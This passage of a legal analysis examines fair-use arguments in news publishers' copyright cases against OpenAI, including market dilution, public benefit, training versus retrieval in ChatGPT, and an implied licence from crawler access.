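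The Didion comparison does not account for scale, which was Chhabria's main reason for the theory. One writer who learns from Hemingway cannot produce a million competing stories. The department makes a stronger argument when it says that no earlier case had depended on dilution and that Congress is better placed to make such a change. Sag agrees with the department. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, calls the Copyright Office's version new and untested. In its motion in the book cases, OpenAI (2026) also argues that the law does not recognise the theory.

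An industry-wide total would be more relevant to dilution than to substitution, because dilution concerns a whole market rather than one article. But DCN's figures do not show that AI-written material caused the fall. If people leave news sites because Google or ChatGPT answers their questions, they are not switching to AI-written news. To support dilution, the publishers would need evidence that readers had moved to competing AI-written articles or sites. The plaintiffs in Kadrey lost because they lacked this kind of evidence.

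### Benefits to the public

In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court said that a judge assessing market harm may also consider the public benefits of the copying. The Department of Justice relies heavily on this to argue that language models help people write, do research and protect national security, and that these benefits far outweigh any harm from competition. It also argues that licence fees would favour the largest technology companies, which could afford them, and established publishers, which would receive most of the money.

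The publishers answer that the public also benefits from original reporting, which somebody has to fund. The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument in the *Internet Archive* case. Free books would have helped readers in the short term, but the court was concerned that authors and publishers would have less reason to produce new ones.

DCN's claim about revenue fits best here, as a general fact about the industry. If publishers lose so many readers that they can't pay reporters, the public loses news and ChatGPT has less to retrieve. The evidence for this is still limited, because advertising revenue has fallen at only some large publishers. A judge would also have to ask how much of the loss would continue if ChatGPT stopped using the plaintiffs' articles but Google kept summarising the web.

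### Training

If Stein considers training alone, lost traffic is unlikely to affect his decision much. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both found training highly transformative, and a more transformative use can be fair despite more market harm. The Department of Justice goes further and says that the effects of later outputs are irrelevant to whether training was fair.

Sag supports OpenAI on training but does not fully separate training from outputs. He judges whether training is transformative by what a model produces under realistic conditions, so the publishers could use outputs to challenge the training if ordinary users often received their articles. OpenAI's evidence suggests that users rarely do. Its expert tested 710 randomly chosen articles and found no verbatim copying in more than 68,000 outputs.

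Sag also says that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as harm in appropriate circumstances, and that a company's failure to obtain lawful access to a work may be relevant to the fourth factor. If OpenAI should have bought access to an article before training on it, the obvious loss is the price of that access, and a fall in monthly visitors would be a poor measure of it.

The Copyright Alliance disputes the premise that training is transformative. It argues that the Supreme Court's decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) undermines the older cases the defendants rely on. In that case, a foundation licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine, and the court put great weight on the fact that the portrait served the same purpose as the photograph it was based on. The publishers can argue that articles and chatbot answers both inform readers about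 the news. But that comparison concerns answers more than training, so it helps them more in the dispute over retrieval.

### Retrieval

Retrieval brings the copying and the lost visit much closer together, because both can happen when a reader asks about the news. OpenAI describes Browse as a research tool that extracts facts, while the publishers see it as a service that uses their articles for their original purpose of telling people the news.

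Suppose a newspaper spends six months finding out that a city official took bribes. ChatGPT fetches the article and gives a user the official's name and the amount of the bribes in one sentence. The user does not visit the newspaper's website. OpenAI copied the whole article to produce that sentence, but the sentence contains only facts.

The argument for OpenAI is that only expression shown to the user can cause relevant harm. Courts have allowed companies to copy protected material internally to reach its unprotected parts. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), for example, Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games. On this view, if anyone may publish the sentence a chatbot shows the user, there is little reason to count the publisher's lost visit just because OpenAI's system copied the article first.

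The publishers can argue that ChatGPT uses an article when it makes an internal copy of it, and that OpenAI could pay for a licence to do so. Texaco's scientists also wanted the facts in the articles they photocopied, and the company still lost its fair-use argument. The comparison is imperfect because people read Texaco's copies in full, while ChatGPT's users do not see the pages it fetches. The case supports a claim for licence fees more clearly than a claim for lost advertising.

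The Wikimedia Foundation partly supports the publishers on retrieval, but it mainly wants chatbots to follow Wikipedia's licence by giving credit and keeping the material open. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so the foundation's argument does not depend on lost advertising revenue. The foundation disagrees with the publishers about scraping, which it does not consider a "use" under copyright law.

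OpenAI has published no answer to DCN's figures. In a 30 October post about the briefs, it accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday", Rijo reports. Its court filings suggest it would answer that publishers cannot own facts, that Goldfarb found no effect on the plaintiffs' traffic, and that anyone who objected could have blocked the crawler.

If Stein accepts that OpenAI had an implied licence until publishers blocked its crawler, he may not have to consider lost traffic for some of the copying, because a copier with a licence does not need fair use. OpenAI says the Times waited nearly a year to block the crawler. If OpenAI had a licence during those months, a fall in visitors over that time would be irrelevant to the claim.

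Stein could also rule for OpenAI on training and send the retrieval claims to trial. A jury would then have to decide how far ChatGPT's answers replaced the plaintiffs' articles. The jury would hear about traffic from the parties' witnesses and would not see DCN's brief.
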